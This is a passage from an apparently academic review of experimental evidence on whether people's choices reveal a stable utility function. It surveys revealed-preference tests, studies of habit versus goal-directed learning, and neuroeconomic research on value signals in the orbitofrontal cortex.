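Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, designed an experiment that can tell some of these cases apart. It tests the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is weaker than GARP because it forbids only direct contradictions between two choices, like those over gum and patches. Someone with complete but intransitive preferences has a fixed ranking for every pair, so she satisfies the weak axiom even when her choices form a longer cycle. This pattern can appear with three goods but not with two, because with two goods every cycle contains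 a direct contradiction.

The participants, 168 students at two Californian universities, each made 50 decisions about how to spend a budget on three securities. They knew that one of three equally likely events would occur and that only the matching security would pay. Twenty-seven participants had no violations. The other 141 all contradicted themselves directly at least once, so complete but intransitive preferences cannot explain the choices of any of them. For all but 4 participants, removing the direct contradictions required reducing the budgets by as much as removing every cycle did.

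Direct contradictions in people's choices could come from either incomplete preferences or plain error. Dembo and colleagues interpret the CCEI as a measure of error. Experiments that let people avoid ranking the options give more direct evidence of gaps in people's preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) let participants choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. Someone who is indifferent between the bets should stop leaving the choice to chance once one bet improves a little. Many participants kept leaving it to chance over a range of improvements, which suggests a gap, although some people may like to randomise as protection against unknown odds.

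In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2022) let participants report that they could not rank two gambles. About 40% did so at least once, but not often. When the experimenters made participants choose, inconsistencies increased. Some of the inconsistencies in ordinary experiments may therefore come from making people choose between options they cannot rank. Philosophers use such gaps in people's preferences to argue against describing human values with a utility function at all.

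The three-security experiment also tested stricter versions of the agent-with-goals model. Since the three events were equally likely, a sensible investor should never hold fewer units of a cheaper security than of a more expensive one. The smoker's baskets show why, if gum and patches are treated as securities that pay out in two equally likely events. In the first week she pays €10 for 4 units of the expensive security and 2 of the cheap one, when 2 of the expensive and 4 of the cheap would give her the same odds of the same payouts for €8. This purchase alone can't violate GARP, because a violation requires at least two choices, but it does violate first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble with better odds of reaching every sum of money is better.

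Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, adds the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third gamble, C, to a coin toss between B and C. Since Maurice Allais published his critique in 1953, theorists have mostly tried to repair expected utility by relaxing this axiom.

Dembo and colleagues calculated three efficiency scores for each participant, measuring how closely their choices fitted three kinds of utility function. With a threshold of 0.95, some utility function fitted the choices of 63.1% of participants, one that also respects dominance fitted 28.0%, and an expected utility function fitted 16.1%. After allowing for inconsistency and violations of dominance, they found that also requiring independence made the fit little worse for most participants. Theories that relax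 only independence are therefore unlikely to fit these people's choices much better than expected utility does.

### Preferences that depend on the question

In the experiments above, participants only decided how to spend a budget. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that preferences can reverse when the question changes. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but demanded more money to sell the second. A utility function fitted to their choices would therefore predict their prices incorrectly.

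This finding has held up well. Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated it with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that it came from faults in the psychologists' methods, such as weak incentives, but the reversals persisted with real money and better controls. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one. On this account, people focus on the size of the prize when they price a bet and on the odds when they choose between bets.

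Other evidence for constructed preferences is less secure. A standard example is the anchoring effect in which people's social security numbers influence what they will pay. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects in similar experiments. People may construct some preferences on the spot without being swayed by every number they see.

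### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

A supporter of the agent-with-goals model can call all these violations mistakes. The smoker who buys inconsistent baskets may have a utility function and fail to act on it. But she may instead reject the standard of consistency, and her choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people accept six axioms of choice. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a simple rule illustrated with coloured circles. They decided whether to let the rule determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. To check that participants were not just agreeing with everything, the researchers included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and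 B to C should get C rather than A. About 85% accepted each axiom, and about 10% accepted each opposite.

Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting an axiom evidently did not make people more likely to follow it. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was.

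| Axiom | What it requires | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whoever picks A over B does so every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Whoever picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | A part that two lotteries share makes no difference | 55% | 0% | 41% |
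| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | The lottery with better odds of reaching every sum wins | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. When a participant corrects a lottery choice, Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choice as a mistake by her own standards. This assumes that her revised choice is a better guide to what she wants, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be learned from observation. Most people would probably accept it here, since she made the revision after seeing both the rule and its conflict with her original choice.

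People corrected themselves most often on the top three axioms in the table, which any utility function requires. They did so less often on the axioms that give expected utility theory its particular form. This might mean that people care more about having a coherent ranking than about the rest of the theory. But the axioms in the lower half of the table are also harder to apply, and many people may not have corrected those conflicts because they didn't notice them.

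Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data. The pooled figure of 47% gives more weight to axioms with more lottery questions and to people with more violations, and the original tests did not account for many answers coming from the same person. After adjusting for these problems, they found only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, whose violations participants were more likely to correct than violations of the opposite rule. They conclude that people do not robustly see violations of the other four as mistakes. This conclusion is doubtful for the consistency axiom. Participants corrected 79% of its violations, and the comparison failed largely because so few people had accepted the opposite rule.

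Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered online replication with 451 participants, testing only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% also accepted its opposite. Someone who accepts both a rule and its opposite is not expressing a considered view about either, so acceptance is weak evidence of what online participants want. Those who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the direction of the original result, but the correction rate for the axiom was much lower than the laboratory rate of about 71%.

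Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that absurd opposites make ordinary axioms look better than they are, so they left them out. They also called the rules "choice assistants", had participants review all their choices about an axiom together, and used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. One of their pairs looked like this:

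| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and lottery 2 only 58%. By the dominance principle, everyone should choose lottery 1. But if the last column is drawn, someone who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that lottery 2 would have paid €30. She might sensibly choose lottery 2 to avoid that regret.

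Herweg and colleagues tested 237 participants in Bonn on four axioms. Of the violations they could classify clearly, 69.58% were intentional and 30.42% were mistakes. They called a violation intentional if the participant still broke the axiom at the end and did not want it to determine her choices, and a mistake if she ended up accepting the axiom and following it. When they restricted the data to people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

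| Axiom | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whose violations the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked people who had declined an axiom to reconsider breaking it, so they left out the people most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues included them, but counted a violation as a mistake only if the participant changed her choices. If she had declined the axiom, broken it and then changed nothing, they counted the violation as intentional. About 71% of the intentional violations came from people who had declined the axiom from the start. Some of them may have rejected the axiom, but others may just have wanted to make their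 own choices.

Regret does not seem to explain most of the intentional violations either. Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries to another 112 people in a format that hides what the other lottery would have paid in the same event. For the three axioms other than dominance, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. Nobody violated dominance, because this format made the better lottery easy to spot. Many of the earlier violations of dominance therefore probably came from failing to notice the better lottery.

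An older line of work suggests that people resist at least the independence axiom. In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument for a version of it, and many kept the choices that violated it. S. J. Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 and 2025 with real payments and larger samples, and again found that people often kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence in a follow-up with 500 people online. Participants who had accepted the axiom and those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to match the rule they had accepted equally often, in 31% of cases.

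### What consistent choices leave open

Most people in these experiments did not choose exactly as if they were maximising one utility function. That model is still a reasonably good approximation when people answer many similar questions about money. The median CCEI among the Californian students, for example, was 0.968. But the experiments give little support to the idea that one function would also fit the same people's selling prices, or that people are equally reliable in everything they do. If people's preferences leave some options unranked, choosing more carefully would not produce such a function either. An AI that fitted one anyway would have to rank those options itself.

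Even perfect consistency would not show how a person reached her choices. One student in the three-security experiment spent roughly the same amount on each security, whatever the prices. Someone maximising expected utility would do this if her utility were the logarithm of her payout. If she holds x tokens of a security, the last one is worth 1/x to her and costs p. She does best when the value per euro, 1/(p · x), is the same for every security, which means spending the same amount, p · x, on each. The student might have calculated this, or she might have followed the rule "split the money evenly". Both procedures lead to the same purchases at every set of prices, so further budget decisions could not show which one she used.

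Inconsistent choices are no more informative than consistent ones, since a brain could store values and read them imprecisely. Offering people more choices therefore can't test the mechanism reading. Researchers could instead make an outcome unpleasant after a person has learned how to get it, for example, and see whether she still pursues it.

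## Learning experiments on goals and habits

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version with rats. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then pairs the pellets with a toxin so that the rat no longer wants them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test, because a rat that received one could learn from it that pressing now leads to something bad.

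Two kinds of learning could make the rat press the lever. It may have learned that pressing produces pellets, in which case it should stop once pellets disgust it. Or training may have tied the press directly to the sight of the lever. That link contains no information about pellets, so nothing done to the pellets away from the lever can weaken it. Once pellets disgusted them, rats with moderate training stopped pressing but rats with much longer training carried on, which suggests that the longer training had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. This persistence counts against the mechanism reading.

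### Learning with and without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning theory makes a similar distinction. A model-free learner stores a value Q for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The difference r − Q is called the reward prediction error. A model-based learner also learns where each action tends to lead, and uses this to calculate the action's value when it chooses. If the pellets become disgusting, it can stop pressing at once, whereas a model-free learner has to press and get the bad pellets before its stored value falls. Many researchers therefore treat model-free learning as the mathematical form of habit. On this account, even a habit depends on a stored value, which may be out of date.

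The two-step task distinguishes the two kinds of learner. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a participant chooses one of two rockets, lands on a planet and asks an alien there for a reward. Rocket A flies to the yellow planet 70% of the time and to the red planet 30% of the time, and rocket B does the reverse. Suppose every rocket and planet starts with a value of 0.5 and α is 0.2. The participant takes rocket A, lands on red, the less likely planet, and receives a reward of 1. The red planet's value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

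| | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rocket A | 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 |
| Value of rocket B | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 |
| Next choice | A | B |

The model-free learner again chooses the rocket that preceded the reward, while the model-based learner switches to the rocket that usually goes where the reward was. From many trials, researchers can estimate how far a person's choices follow each pattern.

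### Whether experiments can give people habits

Experimenters have struggled to produce habits in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known success, by Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing. Three later studies, one of them done in a brain scanner like the original, failed to find this effect of training.

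Two of the three research teams noticed that most of their participants had kept pressing even after only one day of training, and proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that more training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants didn't have to eat the food they won right away, so someone who was full could sensibly collect it for later. Others might have pressed because they were bored or thought a high score would please the experimenters.

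To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, participants learned that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 fell into a group that clearly cut back on the losing item. This group included 77% of those trained for three days and 56% of those trained for one, the opposite of what would be expected if longer training strengthened habits. Most of the remaining 36 also cut back a little.

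The researchers had predicted a single group of goal-directed participants. But members of the unexpected second group rated the losing item as less unpleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the change. Across all participants, those who rated the two items further apart tended to change their behaviour more (a correlation of 0.32). The corresponding correlations in the two snack studies were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest and come from exploratory analyses, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but perhaps not all.

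Eder and colleagues found a similar pattern with actions prompted by cues. Their 41 participants learned which symbols went with which of three invented currencies, and separately which buttons earned each one. Seeing a symbol then made them press the button for the matching currency more often. This effect disappeared once the currency became worthless. In an earlier experiment, the researchers made lemonade taste bad, and the effect disappeared only if participants had to drink it straight after the test. People who could put off drinking it had less reason to resist the cue.

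These results show a weakness of outcome devaluation in humans. People may keep pressing because they are pursuing a goal the experimenter overlooked, or stop because they are deliberately suppressing a habit. In newer designs, researchers therefore try to train people outside the laboratory or test them before they can suppress a habit.

One such design forces people to answer quickly. Participants practise which key goes with which picture, and then some of the pairings change. Heavily trained participants often pressed the old key when they had to respond within 300 to 600 milliseconds, but not when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025), a preprint, reports a similar effect without a deadline, using a task that takes less than an hour. Participants moved a figure through a small maze for 200 or 600 training trials, then learned a second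 set of rules in which two of the keys were swapped. In the final test, the two sets alternated unpredictably and participants could correct themselves. The group with 600 trials made more early errors that followed the first set of rules, but its later responses were about as accurate as the other group's. A person can evidently have a habit and a goal that conflict, with the habit acting sooner.

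*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) moved the training to participants' phones. Participants could open an app whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money, at a small cost per visit. On the third or tenth day, a message told them that their warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose money. Most visits then stopped in all three groups. According to the fitted statistical model, visits fell by about 88% in the group with short training and by 72 to 77% in the two groups with long training, as would be expected if longer training forms habits. However, a prespecified index of each person's adjustment showed a negligible difference, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training.

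### Alcohol as a harder case

Addiction seems a more likely place to find behaviour that no longer depends on goals. Giannone and colleagues reviewed human studies and did a meta-analysis of experiments on alcohol and habit. The meta-analysis includes only animals, so it can't establish that people dependent on alcohol drink out of habit.

Some animal results fit the habit account well. In one experiment, rats pressed one lever for alcohol and another for food. Pairing the alcohol and food with poison reduced their presses for food but not for alcohol. In another experiment, rats became insensitive to devaluation after four weeks of working for alcohol, while rats working for sugar were still sensitive after eight weeks.

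Other results are less favourable. In two studies, researchers gave rats alcohol for weeks and then let them choose between two foods, and the rats still avoided the devalued one. In one of these studies, habits appeared only when the researchers swapped the levers, which made the task harder. In another study, researchers identified rats with signs resembling human alcohol dependence. These rats drank more than others, worked harder for alcohol and put up with more unpleasantness to get it, but their behaviour was no more habitual.

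Giannone and colleagues conclude that habitual and goal-directed control both contribute to decisions, and that long exposure to alcohol can shift the balance towards automatic responses. They also mention a rival theory, from Hogarth, that addiction is mainly a matter of excessive goal-directed behaviour. On that theory, the smoker from earlier sections lights up because she has an excessive desire to relieve her craving. An assistant would need to know which account is true of her. If she smokes from habit, changing her route past the kiosk might be enough, but if she seeks relief, she will probably find another way to get it.

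### Learning from reward without storing values

The standard account of habit still gives the mechanism reading considerable support, because a model-free learner stores a value for every action. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) challenges that account. It analysed seven datasets with 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always truthful. Each block contained two to six pictures. People can hold a few pictures in working memory, which briefly stores information in current use, but larger blocks exceed its capacity, so any slower kind of learning should show up there.

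Every picture had two wrong keys. Whenever a participant pressed one, Collins counted how often they had already pressed it for that picture and how often they had pressed the other. Someone who lowers an action's value after each failure should tend to avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. Participants did this in blocks with few pictures. In blocks of six pictures, the tendency seemed to vanish in four of the five datasets that included them. Late in learning, participants in two datasets favoured the wrong key they had pressed more often before. Random guessing can't explain this, because enough guessing to produce the pattern would have made their overall accuracy much worse.

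Collins compared two kinds of model. Both contain a working memory that learns quickly from feedback and soon forgets. One adds a standard value learner, and the other adds a habit module that strengthens the link between a picture and a key whenever the person presses that key. The habit module's rule is

H ← H + α · (1 − H)

The habit module's formula replaces the reward r with 1, whatever the outcome. Suppose a participant presses a wrong key with a starting strength of 1/3, and α is 0.1. The value learner lowers the strength to 0.30, while the habit module raises it to 0.40. The habit module therefore makes him more likely to repeat his mistake, and only working memory counteracts this.

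The model with working memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets and in the seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials, although such tasks should favour gradual value learning. Collins also tested versions of the value-learning model that could forget, ignore errors or prefer particular keys, among other changes, but none reproduced the errors people made. In the habit module of the best-fitting model, a wrong answer may strengthen a link less than a right answer does, but it never weakens the link.

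In simulations, a habit module that learns from its own mistakes in this way performed at chance alone but did well when combined with working memory. Working memory steers the person towards actions that were just rewarded, and the habit module strengthens those actions because the person takes them more often. In a simulated choice between two options, the habit module's preferences came to resemble those of a value learner. Many earlier experiments used two options, so researchers may have mistakenly credited their results to value learning.

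This is a serious problem for the version of the mechanism reading in which the brain keeps a lasting record of how good each action is. On Collins's account, the lasting record only reflects how often the person has done something. Each cigarette on the balcony would strengthen the smoker's link between balcony and cigarette, even if she enjoyed none of them. An observer who took the strength of that link for a value would conclude that she loves smoking there. The account still includes goals, because participants wanted to answer correctly and used feedback held in working memory to do so.

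Collins does not rule out value learning, because a model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse. She also notes that when experimenters test people again later, without feedback and when working memory can no longer help, the results agree with standard accounts of value learning. People may therefore have a slow value-learning process that contributes little to tasks like hers.

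### Other models of the same kind of learning

Two other projects used computers to search for better models, and their results support Collins's view that memory is important. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) studied 862 people who chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The best standard value-learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A neural network that could remember past trials in any form predicted 68.3%.

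The researchers then built a hybrid that still stored one value per action but could learn any formula for updating it. It predicted 60.8%, barely better than the standard model, and learned a formula close to the standard one, so a wrong formula does not explain the shortfall. Storing a single running value per action seems to leave out things that people remember and use, and Eckstein and colleagues found that successful models need richer and more flexible memory.

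In the preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices. For a human task of the same design, the programs replaced the value of the chosen action with the latest reward, instead of adjusting it gradually. The values of the other actions drifted towards an average of recent rewards. If a participant wins 90 points and then 40 from the same key, that key's value becomes 40, but the 90 has raised the values of the other three keys. The programs therefore predict that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data.

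A value that the next reward overwrites is much like what working memory holds in Collins's model. But the programs keep a value for every action, including those not chosen, whereas the lasting part of Collins's model contains no values. Some of the programs also cancel the tendency to repeat an action as soon as the person does something else once, which is hard to reconcile with a habit that builds up slowly. The tasks may partly explain this difference, because Collins's participants could rely on a correct answer that stayed the same throughout a block, while people facing drifting payoffs have little use for a lasting habit. None of the three studies supports a model with one slowly adjusted value per action.

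### Outcomes that become rewards because of a goal

None of these models explains why some outcomes count as rewards. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) studies how people can make something rewarding by adopting it as a goal. Participants again learned which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled the goal and the other a non-goal, and a correct answer produced the goal image. People learned from these images even though the images had no value outside the task.

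However, participants learned less well from goal images than from points. In the first experiment, with 54 participants, accuracy was lower even when the same goal image applied throughout a block, and it fell further as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. Participants only had to remember one pair of images at a time, so the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the whole set.

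The second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number of images constant. In some blocks, a simple rule such as "all the filled shapes" identified every goal image. In others, participants needed a combination of shape, colour and filling to identify them. Accuracy was higher with the simple rule, by somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points. Molinaro and Collins propose that people turn their goals into a compact reward function, which they can eventually apply without effort.

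This reverses the usual order of explanation in reinforcement learning, which derives goals from a fixed reward function. In these experiments, the goal determines what counts as a reward, sometimes for a single trial. A reward function inferred from these participants would assign value to a coloured pattern that meant nothing to them an hour later. The smoker who marks each day without a cigarette on a calendar may likewise find the marks rewarding only while she is trying to quit.

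The experiments do not establish what kind of learning these rewards support. Molinaro and Collins used blocks of six pictures to bring out reinforcement learning, but Collins had found no sign of it in people's errors in blocks of that size. People may simply use the goal images to identify the correct answers and hold them in working memory. In that case they would be using a goal to interpret feedback, without attaching a lasting value to anything.

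### From keys and points to lifelong values

Gera and colleagues point out that most of these tasks take an hour or a few days, while everyday habits form over weeks or months. Failing to create a habit in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that people have few habits. The experimenter also gives participants their goal, which is to earn points, so the tasks show little about how people come to care about health or honesty.

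It would be hard to extend outcome devaluation to such values. An experimenter can make gold worthless with one message, but would have to make someone stop caring about honesty to see whether she still told the truth. A habit can also serve a value that the person still holds. If the smoker trains herself, out of concern for her health, to chew gum at the bus stop until she does it without thinking, a devaluation test would correctly classify the chewing as a habit but would not reveal that concern.

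## Brain recordings and the search for a value signal

If the mechanism reading is right, recordings of brain activity should reveal values that help determine choices. Researchers in neuroeconomics have looked for such values since about 2000, mostly in monkeys, rats and people choosing between drinks, snacks and consumer goods.

Most of them work from the common-currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain compares different goods by converting them into amounts on one scale. When the smoker decides between a cigarette on the balcony and a game of cards with her daughter, her brain would combine pleasure, cost, effort and delay into one number for each option and choose the higher. As Hayden and Niv (2021) point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, an option's number must not depend on the alternatives, and it must show how much better one option is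 than another, not only which is better.

Economists seldom claim that people actually calculate the values of their options. In Milton Friedman's "as-if" reading, people making economic choices are like a skilled billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he knew geometry but doesn't need to know any. Neuroeconomists have generally assumed that the brain really does the calculation.

### Three kinds of cell

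Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, reported the best-known evidence. The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the brain, just behind the eyes. In experiments of this kind, a monkey chooses between varying amounts of two juices, A and B, while electrodes record single neurons. Leaving aside any effect of the order of the offers, its choices fit the formula

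P(B) = Φ(η · log(q_B / (ρ · q_A)))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. ρ is an exchange rate. If ρ is 3, the monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B. η sets how reliably the monkey takes the better offer, much like β in the Boltzmann rule. The table shows three choices for a monkey with a ρ of 3, and values are measured in drops of B.

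| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 5 of B | 3 | 5 | B | 5 |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |

The researchers found three groups of neurons, which correspond to the columns. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices, chosen juice cells respond to which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells follow the value of whatever it picks. A chosen value cell should respond equally in the last two rows, although the monkey gets two drops of one juice in one case and six drops of another in the other. The two are equal only in the monkey's preferences, so a signal that measures value in a common currency has to respond equally to both.

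The orbitofrontal cortex has signals for both the offer values that a comparison needs and the chosen juice that it produces, so the whole decision might happen there. But Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that neurons all over the brain change their firing with reward value, even in the primary visual cortex. In one experiment on monkeys and one on rats, value-related signals appeared in the ventral striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward learning, before they appeared in the frontal areas. Stott and Redish suggest that the brain may contain several decision systems that each calculate value differently. If those systems ranked the same options differently, no single utility function would describe them all.

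### Stimulating and silencing the region

Recordings show only that neurons fire in step with value. To learn whether the firing affects choices, researchers have to interfere with it.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes two rounds of electrical stimulation in monkeys. The monkeys saw two juice offers one after the other, and an electrode delivered current during one of them. In the earlier round, currents of 25 to 125 microamperes biased the monkeys' choices, as if the current had distorted the offer values. The strongest current also made choices more variable when delivered during the second offer, but it may have spread to fibres that connect other areas.

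The later round used only 5 to 15 microamperes in two monkeys. The exchange rate ρ barely changed. Choices became more variable, meaning η fell, but only when the current came during the second offer. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison, which can't begin until the monkey has seen both offers. Noise in the values could also lower η, but then stimulation during the first offer should have had some effect. The monkeys didn't respond more slowly, make more errors or repeat earlier choices more often, so loss of interest is an unlikely explanation.

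Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched the neurons off instead. Six rats chose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets, such as banana and bacon, by touching symbols on a screen. The researchers had made neurons in the medial part of the region sensitive to light, and silenced them with a laser on half of the trials. Across 50 sessions, the average exchange rate was about 1.65 with the laser on or off, and the laser did not make choices more variable. The test would have detected a change of about a tenth. The silencing evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task. The group had already silenced the lateral part in other rats, also without affecting choice.

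| Animal | Area | Intervention | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Central orbitofrontal cortex | Current of 25–125 microamperes | Biased, and more variable at the highest current |
| Monkey | Central orbitofrontal cortex | Current of 5–15 microamperes | More variable, same exchange rate |
| Mouse | Orbitofrontal cortex | Silencing with light | More variable, with a return to fixed routines |
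| Rat | Lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Silencing with light | None |
| Rat | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | Silencing with light | None |
| Human | Medial orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas | Lasting damage | Often somewhat more variable |

Species differences may explain part of the disagreement, but differences between parts of the region probably explain less than they seem to. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025), a review of theories about this region, places the monkey recordings and stimulation in its central part, which neither rat experiment targeted by name. But the names may not match across species. Monkeys with damage to the central part keep choosing a food they have just eaten their fill of, while monkeys with damage to the lateral part do not. In rats, silencing the lateral part disrupted a similar adjustment to devalued food. The rat's lateral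 part may therefore serve some of the same functions as the monkey's central part, and silencing it left choice intact.

The two kinds of intervention also test different things. Stimulation adds a false signal to a working circuit, whereas silencing shows whether the animal can manage without that circuit. A region could contribute to every choice and still be dispensable if others can take over. Gardner and colleagues favour this view, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, a 2023 study, lists several other regions that contain value signals and affect decisions when researchers manipulate them. The mouse result is harder to explain this way, because silencing did disrupt choice.

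Evidence from people also points to several circuits. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that includes the medial orbitofrontal cortex. One patient, known as EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. In group studies, however, the effects on choice were small and didn't always appear. When patients chose repeatedly between the same options, their preferences varied more than other people's but remained fundamentally transitive.

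### When people have to pick the worst option

Participants in choice experiments nearly always have to pick the option they like best. The most rewarding option is then also the one that best fits the instruction, so a brain signal that tracks one will also track the other. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from fit with the instruction in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*. In each of two studies, 30 people rated consumer goods and then saw sets of four. They picked the best item in some blocks and the worst in others.

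When the whole set of items was attractive, people were faster to pick the best item but slower to pick the worst. The second study also measured brain activity with a scanner that detects changes in blood oxygen. Suppose someone asked to pick the worst item chooses one she rates 2, while the others average 6. Her choice is 4 points less rewarding than the alternatives but fits her goal 4 points better. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum rose with how well the choice fit the goal, and no analysis found that it tracked the difference in reward. Activity also tracked how rewarding the set was overall, whether people were picking the best or the worst item, so these areas carry some information about reward itself.

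In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) gave people goals unrelated to what they liked. Thirty participants imagined that their cargo plane had crashed on a desert island. They rated 120 items for how useful each would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.12.

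The next day, participants chose between pairs of items in a scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the difference in the items' usefulness for the current goal, but not their usefulness for the other goal or what participants thought they were worth in money. Castegnetti and colleagues also found a pattern of activity that represented usefulness the same way under both goals. This supports the idea of a common scale, but an item's position on it changes as soon as the goal changes. The chair had value only because of a goal that someone had just adopted, like the meaningless images that became rewarding in Molinaro and Collins's learning experiments.

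### Whether the brain computes economic value at all

Hayden and Niv make a more radical objection, accepting that the brain can compute values when it has to but doubting that it normally does. People will take an orange over a car when they are very thirsty, or the car when they have to get across town, without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare prices first and then locations, or take the flat that is best on the most features. In laboratory studies where people choose what information to see, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, whereas the common-currency hypothesis would suggest that they add up everything about one option first.

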